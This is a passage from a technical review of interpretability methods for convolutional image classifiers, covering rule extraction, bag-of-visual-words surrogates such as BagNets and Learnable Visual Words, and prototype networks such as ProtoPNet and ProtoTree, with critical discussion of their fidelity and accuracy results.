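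They also tested the explanations on the network itself by removing all the filters assigned to one part, such as the breast, and comparing the change in the network's score with the contribution that the tree gave that part. At the second level, the average error was 1.3% of the mean score. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness than ERIC or NeSyFOLD offers, although a small error means less if the contributions themselves are small. The part names are crude. On CUB, each filter got the name of the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape or tail), so a filter for wings could not be named correctly. The extra loss also does not work with skip connections, which rules out ResNet-50.

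### Spatial relations and a masking test

Rules about active filters cannot distinguish a face from a jumble of eyes, nose and mouth, since the same filters may respond to both. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CoReX, which records where each concept lies. CoReX passes the network's score for a class backwards through the layers, dividing it among filters and pixels according to their contributions. It keeps the filters with the largest shares, outlines each one's region, and lists relations between the regions, such as "above", "right of" and "overlaps". A program called Aleph then searches for rules that cover the images the network assigned to the class and none of the others. One such rule is "teapot if the spout is right of the handle", which holds only for teapots that face right.

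CoReX matched the network's labels on 98.6% to 100% of images in four two-class tasks. These figures are less impressive than they look because Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules for the training and test images, and so appear to have measured fidelity on the same images from which Aleph learned the rules. The facts given to Aleph also come from a calculation that starts with the network's score, so they may already contain much of the information needed to predict the network's label.

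The masking experiment is more informative. Finzel and colleagues first switched off the filters that CoReX had rated irrelevant, then also switched off those that appeared in its rules. The table gives the network's F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for perfect classification.

| Task | Filters in the rules | Irrelevant filters off | Rule filters off as well |
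|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or scrambled faces, training images | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Natural or scrambled faces, test images | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women or men, test images | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots or vases, training images | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue, test images | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The network clearly depends on the filters in the rules to classify the faces, but it classified the teapots just as well without them. Other filters may carry the same information, as 488 of the 512 were still on. The experiment had no control in which the same number of other relevant filters was switched off, so even the result for faces doesn't show that the rules contain the most important filters. Switching off filters also doesn't test whether the network uses the spatial relations in the rules. The network must respond to arrangement in some way, because natural and scrambled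 faces contain the same features, but it may not use those particular relations.

A second rule learner, Popper, explained the teapots with 3 concepts in one setting and 370 in another. Both sets of rules matched the network on every image, so perfect fidelity did not show which explanation was closer to the network's computation.

Finzel and colleagues also asked four people with birding experience to rank explanations for sparrows and blackbirds from the CUB dataset. The participants preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either alone. Their agreement was moderate for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and low for blackbirds (0.18). Such rankings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

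### Rules about image patches

Rules that refer to places in the image don't need names for the filters. *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) cuts each image into overlapping patches, usually 7 by 7 pixels, and trains a small network to guess the class from one patch and its position. A second network takes these guesses and the original image and makes the final prediction. The rules explain this second network, which the researchers built for the purpose.

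For each training image, the extraction algorithm builds a rule by adding conditions one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases agreement with the network. It then selects the rules that cover the most images until every training image is covered by at least one. A rule for the digit 0 requires three patches to look like part of a 0 with at least a certain probability, and one pixel to be dark. It covers 3,362 training images and makes no mistakes on either training or test images.

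| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Happy or other faces (FER2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Mean conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Network's accuracy | 99.6% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 98.8% | 72.8% | 86.2% |
| Reported fidelity | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| Test images with no matching rule | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
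| Fidelity where a rule applies | 99.0% | 69.0% | 89.9% |

When no rule applies to an image, the method uses the network's own label, so the reported fidelity counts that image as agreement. The last row excludes these images, which lowers fidelity for CIFAR-10 to (76.55 − 24.42) / 75.58, or 69%. Each CIFAR-10 rule covers only about six of the 50,000 training images, so the full list describes individual cases more than it summarizes how the network works.

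A single rule is short, but its conditions can still be hard to interpret. One rule for trucks requires a patch at the front of the vehicle to resemble a frog, probably because of its brown, grey and blue colours. The rule specifies exactly where the patch is, but the reader has to guess which of its features matter.

### Does one filter detect one thing?

ERIC assumes that each filter represents one concept, as does a method that CoReX relies on. Townsend and colleagues themselves doubted this assumption. They examined the ten images that activated each filter most strongly and found some filters easy to name, such as one for crowds and one for cars. Another, which they called "TreesMisc" because it responded mostly to forest scenes, also responded to cars in two images, a lake in a third and planks of wood in a fourth.

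Padalkar and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues (2017), who found that one filter may represent several concepts. Zhang and colleagues retrain the network because earlier work, which they cite, showed that an ordinary filter usually responds to a mixture of parts and textures. Even after retraining, they say, a filter only roughly represents a part and may respond to the wrong thing in difficult images. Several filters can also respond to much the same thing. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a version of NeSyFOLD that groups filters with similar feature maps before it learns rules.

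NeSyFOLD can give a filter several names. It takes the ten images that activate the filter most, keeps the regions where the filter responds, and uses hand-drawn outlines of objects to score each object by how much of those regions it fills. The label includes every object that scores within a set margin of the highest score. With a margin of 0.1, a filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer is labelled "cabinets, door".

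Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by hand on test images that the rules had classified correctly. For each active filter in the rule that applied, they counted a success if at least one of the objects named in its label was visible in the region where the filter responded. The success rate almost inevitably rose as they allowed more names per filter, because a longer label has more chances to be right. Sparse training gave higher success rates with fewer names, which is better evidence that it produces more specific filters. The check covered only active filters, so it could not show whether "not sink" means that there is no sink. A filter can also stay inactive when a sink is small or partly hidden.

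Giving a filter the wrong name doesn't change fidelity, which depends on whether the filter is active. In the oriole example, suppose the "head" filter responds to any dark shape against a light background. The rule "Scott's oriole if black head" still agrees with the network on five of six images, but a reader would wrongly expect the network to ignore a dark branch against the sky.

A photograph examined by Townsend and colleagues shows this problem. Both the network and the extracted rules labelled a forest road as a desert road. The rule that applied was "desert if grass and no trees", with three separate filters standing for trees. The photograph did contain trees, but perhaps too few to activate those filters. The image counts in favour of the rules' fidelity because both models gave the same wrong label, even though the reason stated in the rule is false.

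## Can a vocabulary of visual words reproduce what a network does?

ERIC and NeSyFOLD build their rules from individual filters, but one filter often responds to several things. In a convolutional network, a visual word is a recurring pattern in the responses of all the filters at one image location, so it can be more specific than any single filter. All classes share one vocabulary of these words, and a simple classifier predicts the label from the words present in an image.

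### How a bag of visual words works

The idea of visual words is older than deep learning and comes from programs that sort documents, which often represent a text by how many times each word occurs and ignore word order. Researchers brought this method to images in the early 2000s, according to *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications* (2023). Images have no ready-made words, so the first step is to build a vocabulary. A program summarises each of many small regions in the training images as a list of numbers, called a descriptor. The k-means algorithm sorts the descriptors into a chosen number of clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a visual word. For a new image, the program assigns each descriptor to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. A classifier takes the resulting histogram as input.

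Suppose a photograph of a Scott's oriole yields 49 descriptors, of which 6 are nearest to "black feathers", 9 to "yellow feathers", 24 to "leaves" and 10 to "bark". If a linear classifier gives these words weights of 0.5, 0.3, −0.05 and 0, the score for "Scott's oriole" is 3.0 + 2.7 − 1.2 + 0 = 4.5. Each patch of yellow feathers adds 0.3, whatever else is in the picture. According to *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019), this independence makes such models easy to interpret. The drawback is that a bird with a yellow head and a black belly could have the same word counts and therefore the same score.

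Early visual-word systems used hand-designed descriptors such as SIFT, while later ones took descriptors from trained networks. *Bags of Local Convolutional Features for Scalable Instance Search* (Mohedano, McGuinness and colleagues, 2016) treated each vector in a VGG-16 feature map as a descriptor and clustered the vectors into 25,000 words. This produced a map with one word for each image location, which the paper used to search for images, not to explain a classifier.

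*Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy a vocabulary of visual words preserves. The base network was a small vision transformer, not a convolutional network, and was tested on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Caltech-101 (about a hundred).

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of SIFT words | 20.2% | not reported |
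| Histogram of words from the network's features | 95.0% | 60.8% |
| Average of the network's features, without words | 94.6% | 76.7% |
| SchemaNet (words and their relations) | 96.0% | 87.6% |
| Full network | 96.7% | 92.5% |

Better descriptors account for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10. But on Caltech-101, word counts scored 16 percentage points lower than averaged features. Zhang, Xue and colleagues attribute this to the missing relations between words. Their model, SchemaNet, also records how close together the words are and how strongly the network's attention mechanism links them, and it recovered most of the loss.

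In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) tested visual words on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They left the network unchanged, clustered the vectors in its layers into words, and trained a linear classifier on the word counts. With about 50 words from the last convolutional layer, the classifier's error rate approached the network's own 8.8%. But they did not report how often the classifier and the network agreed, and two models with an 8.8% error rate could agree on anywhere from 82.4% to 100% of the images. They also trained the vocabulary and classifier to predict the true labels, so a low error rate does not establish that the words reproduce the network's mistakes.

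Their method also links words in successive layers, which can suggest why a network made a mistake. VGG-16 labelled one photograph of a pineapple as a swing. The researchers described the most influential words in the last layer they modelled as a vertical rope shape, sand texture and foliage. This explanation is plausible, and one way to test it would be to edit the vertical line out of the photograph.

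### Adding up evidence from small patches

A visual word taken from a late layer may depend on most of the photograph, because its receptive field is large. BagNets, introduced by Brendel and Bethge, avoid this problem. They modify ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which cover only one location. This reduces the final receptive field from 483 pixels wide to 33, 17 or 9, depending on the version.

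A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into one logit per class. Averaging each class's logits over all patches gives the logit for the whole image. Each location's contribution depends only on a small, known patch, unlike in an ordinary ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge did not assign patches to discrete words because they saw no benefit for interpretability. A BagNet therefore shows exactly how much evidence each patch contributed, but a person still has to guess which feature of the patch mattered.

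With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each covering about 0.6% of the photograph, a BagNet's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of ImageNet images, which matches AlexNet. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels raised the figure to 87.6%, compared with at most 75% for older models based on hand-designed features. BagNets process 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature map less.

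The patches that provide the most evidence for a class reveal some odd shortcuts. For the tench, a large fish, they often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Text on a T-shirt can count as evidence for "book jacket". In one photograph of a cleaver, green cucumber pieces led to the label "Granny Smith", a type of apple. These explanations are faithful to how a BagNet combines its patches, but they don't necessarily apply to an ordinary network, because BagNets learn from ImageNet's labels and not from another network's outputs.

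### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

Brendel and Bethge first compared their models' logits with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for patches 9 pixels wide, 0.79 for 17 pixels and 0.88 for 33 pixels. They describe this as only a first hint, since it does not show how either model reached its outputs. Any two accurate classifiers tend to give high scores to the same correct classes.

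Next, they scrambled the photographs with a texture synthesis algorithm, which roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the images became very hard for people to recognise. The algorithm does not work for ResNet and DenseNet, so the result does not apply to them.

A third test checked whether separate parts of an image contribute independently. If ℓ(x) is the logit for image x and δ₁, δ₂, … are changes to patches that are far enough apart, a BagNet always satisfies

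ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁)] + [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₂)] + …

The equation means that if hiding the oriole's head lowers the class score by 1.0 and hiding its belly lowers it by 0.8, hiding both must lower it by 1.8. The researchers replaced a regular pattern of squares, covering about a quarter of each image, with their average colour. They computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation for ordinary networks. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger ones. Even a high correlation would not show that the equation holds, because the two sides can rise and fall together without being equal.

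Finally, the researchers used BagNet heatmaps to decide which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They masked 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, or about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability of the class that had originally ranked first. A lower probability means the masked regions mattered more to the network.

| Network | BagNet heatmap, 17-pixel patches | DeepLIFT | Gradient saliency |
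|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.369 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 | 0.602 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 | 0.589 |

DeepLIFT and gradient saliency had full access to the network under test, whereas the BagNet had none. The BagNet still did better, which is good evidence that the models depend on similar regions, although masked images, like those used by LIME, differ from ordinary photographs. This result does not show that the models respond to the same features within those regions.

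Overall, the tests show that a BagNet approximates VGG-16 reasonably well, but ResNet and DenseNet less well. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks rely at least partly on small local features and textures. The role of texture is still disputed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Burgert and colleagues, who state in its title that such networks "are not biased towards texture".

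BagNets are useful as components of other models. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) uses one to extract local features in a classifier for a muscle disease. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses one so that the patches a part-based classifier shows match the regions it actually compares.

### Learnable Visual Words

*Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Xiao, Ding and Liu, 2022) proposes LVW, a model designed, unlike BagNets, to have an explicit vocabulary and to match a particular network. It simplifies ProtoPNet by dropping the loss term that ties each learned example of an object part to a single class, so a word for tomatoes could count towards several dishes.

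The base network is a ResNet-34 trained separately for each dataset. LVW uses the same type of network to turn an image into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 128 numbers. Each visual word is also a vector of 128 numbers. There are five words per class, or 505 for the 101 dishes in Food-101. LVW measures how close each word is to the vector at every location, which gives a heatmap for that word. The highest value in the heatmap is the word's score for the image, and a final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the word scores.

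Training minimises the sum

L = L_cls + 0.8·L_c + 10·L_a

where L_cls is the usual classification loss. The clustering loss L_c and the alignment loss L_a are

L_c = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ min_z ‖z − vⱼ‖² and L_a = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Āᵢ − Aᵢᵏ‖².

In the clustering loss, N is the number of training images, z is the vector at any location in image i, and vⱼ is a visual word. The loss is small if every image has at least one location whose vector is close to a visual word. This alone does not guarantee a varied vocabulary, because a single word for a very common pattern could make the loss small.

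The alignment loss compares two heatmaps. The first, Āᵢ, is the base network's Grad-CAM map for image i. LVW builds the second, Aᵢᵏ, from the heatmaps of the k highest-scoring words (ten by default), taking the largest value at each position. The loss pushes Aᵢᵏ towards Āᵢ, so that the highest-scoring words respond in the regions the base network relied on.

Training has three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the words while the final layer stays fixed. Each class has a weight of 1 for its own five words and −0.5 for the others, so the words still start out tied to classes. In the second stage, LVW replaces each word with the nearest vector from any training image, so that a real patch can illustrate the word. It repeats this projection every ten rounds of training. The third stage trains only the final layer, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. In this stage,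 a word can acquire a positive weight for several classes.

### Accuracy and overlap on six datasets

Xiao and colleagues compared LVW with ProtoPNet and two of its descendants. ProtoTree arranges learned examples in a decision tree, and ProtoPShare merges similar ones. All four used a ResNet-34 backbone. The table gives their accuracy on test images.

| Dataset | ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | ProtoPShare | LVW without alignment | LVW |
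|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (10 kinds of object) | 87.40% | 86.33% | 89.58% | 87.04% | 89.55% | 89.75% |
| Oxford Flowers | 98.17% | 86.33% | 30.44% | 87.04% | 89.85% | 91.81% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 92.28% | 82.12% | 62.41% | 74.70% | 85.47% | 86.20% |
| Stanford Dogs | 79.03% | 69.27% | 41.00% | 68.70% | 70.72% | 73.81% |
| Food-101 | 81.60% | 74.93% | 36.37% | 72.37% | 75.03% | 76.33% |
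| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 93.66% | 89.18% | 86.54% | 84.10% | 91.16% | 90.85% |

LVW was more accurate than the three other interpretable models on all six datasets. It was 2.35 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-34 on STL10 and 2.8 to 6.4 points less accurate on the other five. Even without alignment, LVW was more accurate than ProtoPNet on all six with half as many learned vectors per class, which suggests that tying every vector to one class is unnecessary.

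Some of the baseline figures are doubtful. ProtoPNet and ProtoPShare each have exactly the same accuracy on STL10 as on Oxford Flowers, which may be a copying error. ProtoTree's accuracy is only 30% to 41% on three datasets, possibly because its training settings were unsuitable.

The researchers also measured how well the words' combined heatmap overlaps with the Grad-CAM map. They kept the top half of the values in each map, then divided the area kept in both maps by the area kept in at least one. The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

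| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | ProtoPShare | LVW without alignment | LVW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Food-101 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| AwA2 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

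Two unrelated regions that each cover half of an image would on average share a quarter of it and together cover three quarters, which gives a score of about 0.33. Without alignment, LVW scored below this on five of the six datasets. With alignment, a score of 0.80 means that about 89% of each highlighted region lies inside the other. Under a stricter version that keeps only the top tenth of each map, LVW's overlap stayed above roughly 0.2 on the five datasets tested. At 0.2, about a third of each region lies inside the other.

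### Does LVW imitate its base network?

Xiao and colleagues say that LVW preserves "high fidelity" to the base network in both its predictions and its heatmaps. For predictions, however, they report only accuracy. Given those accuracies, LVW and ResNet-34 could agree on anywhere from 58% to 95% of images on Food-101 and from 77% to 98% on STL10. The range on Oxford Flowers is only 90% to 94%, because both models are so accurate. LVW is more accurate than ResNet-34 on STL10, which is good for a classifier but makes it an imperfect surrogate, because the two models must disagree on some images.

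The training losses don't reward agreement either. The classification loss rewards correct labels, and LVW receives only the heatmap from the base network's outputs. Knowledge distillation, by contrast, trains a small "student" network to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student agrees with its teacher more often when it is also trained to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps. The teacher was a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and the student was a ResNet-18.

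| Training of the student | Agreement, 50 images per class | Agreement, all training images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 24.8% | 76.8% |
| Teacher's probabilities | 55.5% | 81.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities and Grad-CAM maps | 61.7% | 81.6% |

Matching the maps helped when data were scarce but added only 0.4 points with the full dataset. A student trained on labels alone agreed with the teacher on 76.8% of images, so a moderately high agreement rate would not prove that LVW had learned to imitate ResNet-34. That rate would have to be compared with the rate for an ordinary model of similar accuracy.

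LVW's overlap scores are also not a separate test of whether the words explain the base network, because they measure almost exactly what the alignment loss optimises. ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPShare were trained without the Grad-CAM maps. LVW's high scores on test images show that the alignment generalised beyond the training images.

Retraining creates another gap, because Xiao and colleagues change the convolutional layers while they learn the words. Each word is therefore a pattern in LVW's features, and ResNet-34 may have no corresponding pattern in its own. Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the network fixed.

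ResNet-34 and LVW could produce identical heatmaps even if ResNet-34 recognised a bird by the shape of its head and LVW responded to the head's colour. The alignment loss also selects words by how strongly they match the image, ignoring their weights in the final layer. A word could therefore fill the correct part of the heatmap without affecting the predicted class, while a word outside the top ten contributed to the decision from another part of the image.

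A photograph of a Greek salad illustrates the difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one. LVW's top words matched patches that Xiao and colleagues identified as cheese crumbs, tomatoes and green vegetables. The other three models matched patches at the edge of the plate, which the researchers considered a poor explanation. But if those models used the plate's edge, the explanation was faithful. Finding out whether ResNet-34 used the cheese would require testing ResNet-34 itself, for example by removing the cheese from the photograph and comparing the change in its output with the change that LVW predicts.

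The results still support the narrower claim that a classifier with a shared vocabulary can come within about six percentage points of ResNet-34's accuracy on these datasets. Using a heatmap from another network to steer the words away from the background improved accuracy on five of the six datasets. LVW is therefore better understood as a model that is interpretable by design, with some guidance from a base network, than as a surrogate.

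Shared words can also describe unfamiliar classes. The researchers gave LVW a photograph of a liger, a lion-tiger cross absent from its training data. The matching words came from a lion's face and mane and a tiger's stripes. LVW could not name the animal, but the matches showed its resemblance to both parent species. Classes can also share words for less useful reasons. In STL10, birds and aeroplanes have many words in common, perhaps because both often appear against the sky.

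### Vocabularies for a frozen network

A more recent model, *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), avoids retraining the convolutional layers. It learns a codebook, a list of vectors that together approximate the features at all image locations. It replaces the network's classification head with one that takes the strongest match for each codebook entry and adds up the matches with non-negative weights. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.85% to 77.86% with a ResNet-50. On CUB, it fell from 88.4% to 87.6% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

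This accuracy depends on using many words at once. When Janusz and colleagues limited each CUB class to its ten most heavily weighted words, accuracy dropped from 87.76% to 67.21%. Further training after the pruning raised it to 86.07%, but a short explanation taken directly from the frozen features would leave out much of the evidence.

The new head learns from the true labels, so ProtoQuant replaces the network's decision rule rather than reproducing it. One experiment comes closer to testing fidelity. It replaces each feature vector with its nearest codebook entry and passes the result to the network's original head. With 500 entries, this was 1.44 points less accurate than using the new head. ProtoQuant reports only accuracy, but comparing the original head's labels before and after the replacement would show directly how much of the network's behaviour the vocabulary preserves.

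Codebook entries are also not automatically interpretable. On CUB, ProtoQuant scored 0.47 out of 1 on a measure of how consistently each entry matches one annotated body part. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) found in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* that entries learned by a game-playing system were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique. Their system did not classify photographs, but the same clustering step doesn't guarantee meaningful entries in image classifiers either.

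One way to make a vocabulary meaningful is to start with words people already use. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) use expert-written terms and rules for identifying bees. They state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process.

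## How do networks classify by comparing object parts?

Learnable Visual Words (LVW) took most of its design from ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) compare its reasoning to that of an ornithologist who explains a difficult identification by pointing out that this head looks like that typical head. ProtoPNet is interpretable by design, so the main questions are how much accuracy it loses and whether its comparisons mean what they appear to mean.

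### From distances to a class score

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as ResNet-34, and adds two layers of 1×1 filters. Together, these layers turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 feature map with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each location. A part prototype is a learned vector of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 across the 200 species in CUB.

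For each prototype p, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² to the vector z at each of the 49 locations. It converts each distance into a similarity

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite for a perfect match. The result is a 7 by 7 map of similarities, which can serve as a heatmap for that prototype. Max pooling keeps only the highest of the 49 values. The last layer then computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the 2,000 highest values.

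The logarithm gives extra weight to very close matches. Halving the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the similarity by 0.68, while halving it from 2 to 1 raises it by only 0.29.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best match scores 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, the first score corresponds to a squared distance just under 0.02, since log(1.02/0.02) ≈ 3.93, and the second to about 0.31. The Brewer's prototype is therefore about four times as far away.

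The network weights these similarities to compute a class score. In an example with invented numbers, each species has only two prototypes, a head and a wing, and the wing prototypes have similarities of 3.1 and 2.6. As in LVW, the weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class.

| Prototype | Similarity | Contribution to "clay-coloured" | Contribution to "Brewer's" |
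|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head | 3.954 | 3.954 | −1.977 |
| Clay-coloured wing | 3.100 | 3.100 | −1.550 |
| Brewer's head | 1.447 | −0.724 | 1.447 |
| Brewer's wing | 2.600 | −1.300 | 2.600 |
| Logit | | 5.03 | 0.52 |

With only these two classes, softmax gives "clay-coloured" a probability of 98.9%. If later training reduces the negative weights to zero, the logits become 7.05 and 4.05, and the probability is 95.3%.

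### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet has the same three training stages as LVW but uses different losses. The first stage, which trains everything except the last layer, minimises the usual classification loss plus λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of two extra terms:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over all locations z in image i and all prototypes p of its own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over all locations z in image i and all prototypes p of other classes

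The cluster loss, Clst, works like LVW's clustering loss but counts only prototypes of the image's own class. The separation loss, Sep, has a minus sign, so it rewards distance from the prototypes of other classes. Together, the two losses favour parts that are typical of one species and absent from the rest. Training needs only species labels, with no annotations of parts such as heads or wings.

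The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, whereas LVW allows vectors from any class. To display a prototype, the method enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the size of that image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. Because receptive fields are large, the rectangle is only an estimate of what the prototype responds to.

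In the third stage, Chen and colleagues penalize only those last-layer weights that connect a prototype to classes other than its own. These weights start out negative, and the penalty is meant to discourage reasoning of the form "this is species B because it does not look like species A". According to *Beyond L₂* (2026), every prototype in a traditional ProtoPNet still slightly influences every class, so the ten prototypes of the winning class do not fully account for its score.

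### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if four assumptions hold:

- The image location nearest to each prototype is the same before and after projection.
- Each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance r from that location. For some δ between 0 and 1, prototypes of the correct class move at most (√(1+δ) − 1)·r, and r is at most √(1−δ). The others move at most θ·r − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
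- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

The correct class's logit then falls by at most Δ = m·log((1+δ)(2−δ)), and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the two highest logits were at least 2Δ apart, the label stays the same.

This guarantee covers very few images in practice. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap must exceed 20·log 2, or about 13.9. This means the network must assign the correct class more than a million times the probability of the runner-up. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 where the first round of training uses −0.5. Measuring accuracy before and after projection is more informative, and for ProtoTree, a later model, the two figures were almost identical (82.19% and 82.20%).

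### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers on CUB photographs cropped to the bird. In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) repeated the comparison on full photographs. All figures are for single models.

| Convolutional layers | Ordinary, cropped | ProtoPNet, cropped | Ordinary, full | ProtoPNet, full |
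|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 75.4% |

On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet loses at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and beats both VGG networks. On full photographs, the loss for the ResNets and DenseNets is 3.6 to 4.9 points. Cropping relies on hand-drawn boxes around the birds, so the results on full photographs better indicate performance when no such boxes are available.

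Results are similar on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. Chen and colleagues report accuracy differences of at most 3 percentage points between ProtoPNet and ordinary networks. With DenseNet-121, for example, *This Looks Like Those* (2023) reports 86.8% for ProtoPNet and 89.7% for the ordinary network.

Adding up the logits of several ProtoPNets raises accuracy. An ensemble of three reached 84.8% on cropped CUB photographs and 91.4% on Stanford Cars. On full CUB photographs, three models that separately scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% reached 80.8% together. Ensembles usually help ordinary networks too, and Chen and colleagues did not test comparable ensembles of those, so the higher scores do not show that interpretability no longer reduces accuracy. An ensemble of three also has about 6,000 prototypes to inspect.

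### A tree of part tests

Even a single ProtoPNet makes 2,000 comparisons for each bird. ProtoTree, introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020), arranges prototypes in a binary tree so that a reader can follow a single path. Each branching point measures the distance d from one prototype to the nearest image location, then sends the image right with weight exp(−d) and left with the remaining weight. At the distances in the sparrow example, about 0.14 and 0.55, the weights to the right would be 0.87 and 0.57.

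An image therefore reaches every leaf with some probability, the product of the weights along the path to that leaf. Each leaf stores a probability for every species, and the prediction is the weighted average over all leaves. A tree of height 9 starts with 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either predict one species or spread their probability almost evenly across species. Removing the near-even leaves cuts the tree to about 202 prototypes and barely changes its accuracy.

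Nauta and colleagues then simplified predictions by using only the most probable leaf. This gave the same label as the full tree on 99.9% of test images, with an average of 8.3 tests per image. A short path therefore summarizes very well how the tree uses its prototypes, although it does not explain why the convolutional layers produce similar representations for two patches.

Some of the tests are easy to misread. One tree separated the gray catbird from the black tern by whether a green leaf was present, because the terns in the training photographs usually appear against sky or water. Prototypes near the root were sometimes less clear than those farther down the tree. Nauta and colleagues attribute this to the binary structure, which requires a single patch to split the data into two groups.

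### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, even where species look alike. Its separation loss can also push near-identical parts far apart in feature space if they belong to different species. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, merge such duplicates after training. They consider two prototypes p and q similar if both give nearly the same scores across the training images:

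similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (s(x, p) − s(x, q))²

At each step, the algorithm merges the most similar pairs of prototypes, adds their weights together and retrains the last layer. One merged prototype replaced 18 prototypes from 17 species, and all 18 showed a belly brighter than the wings.

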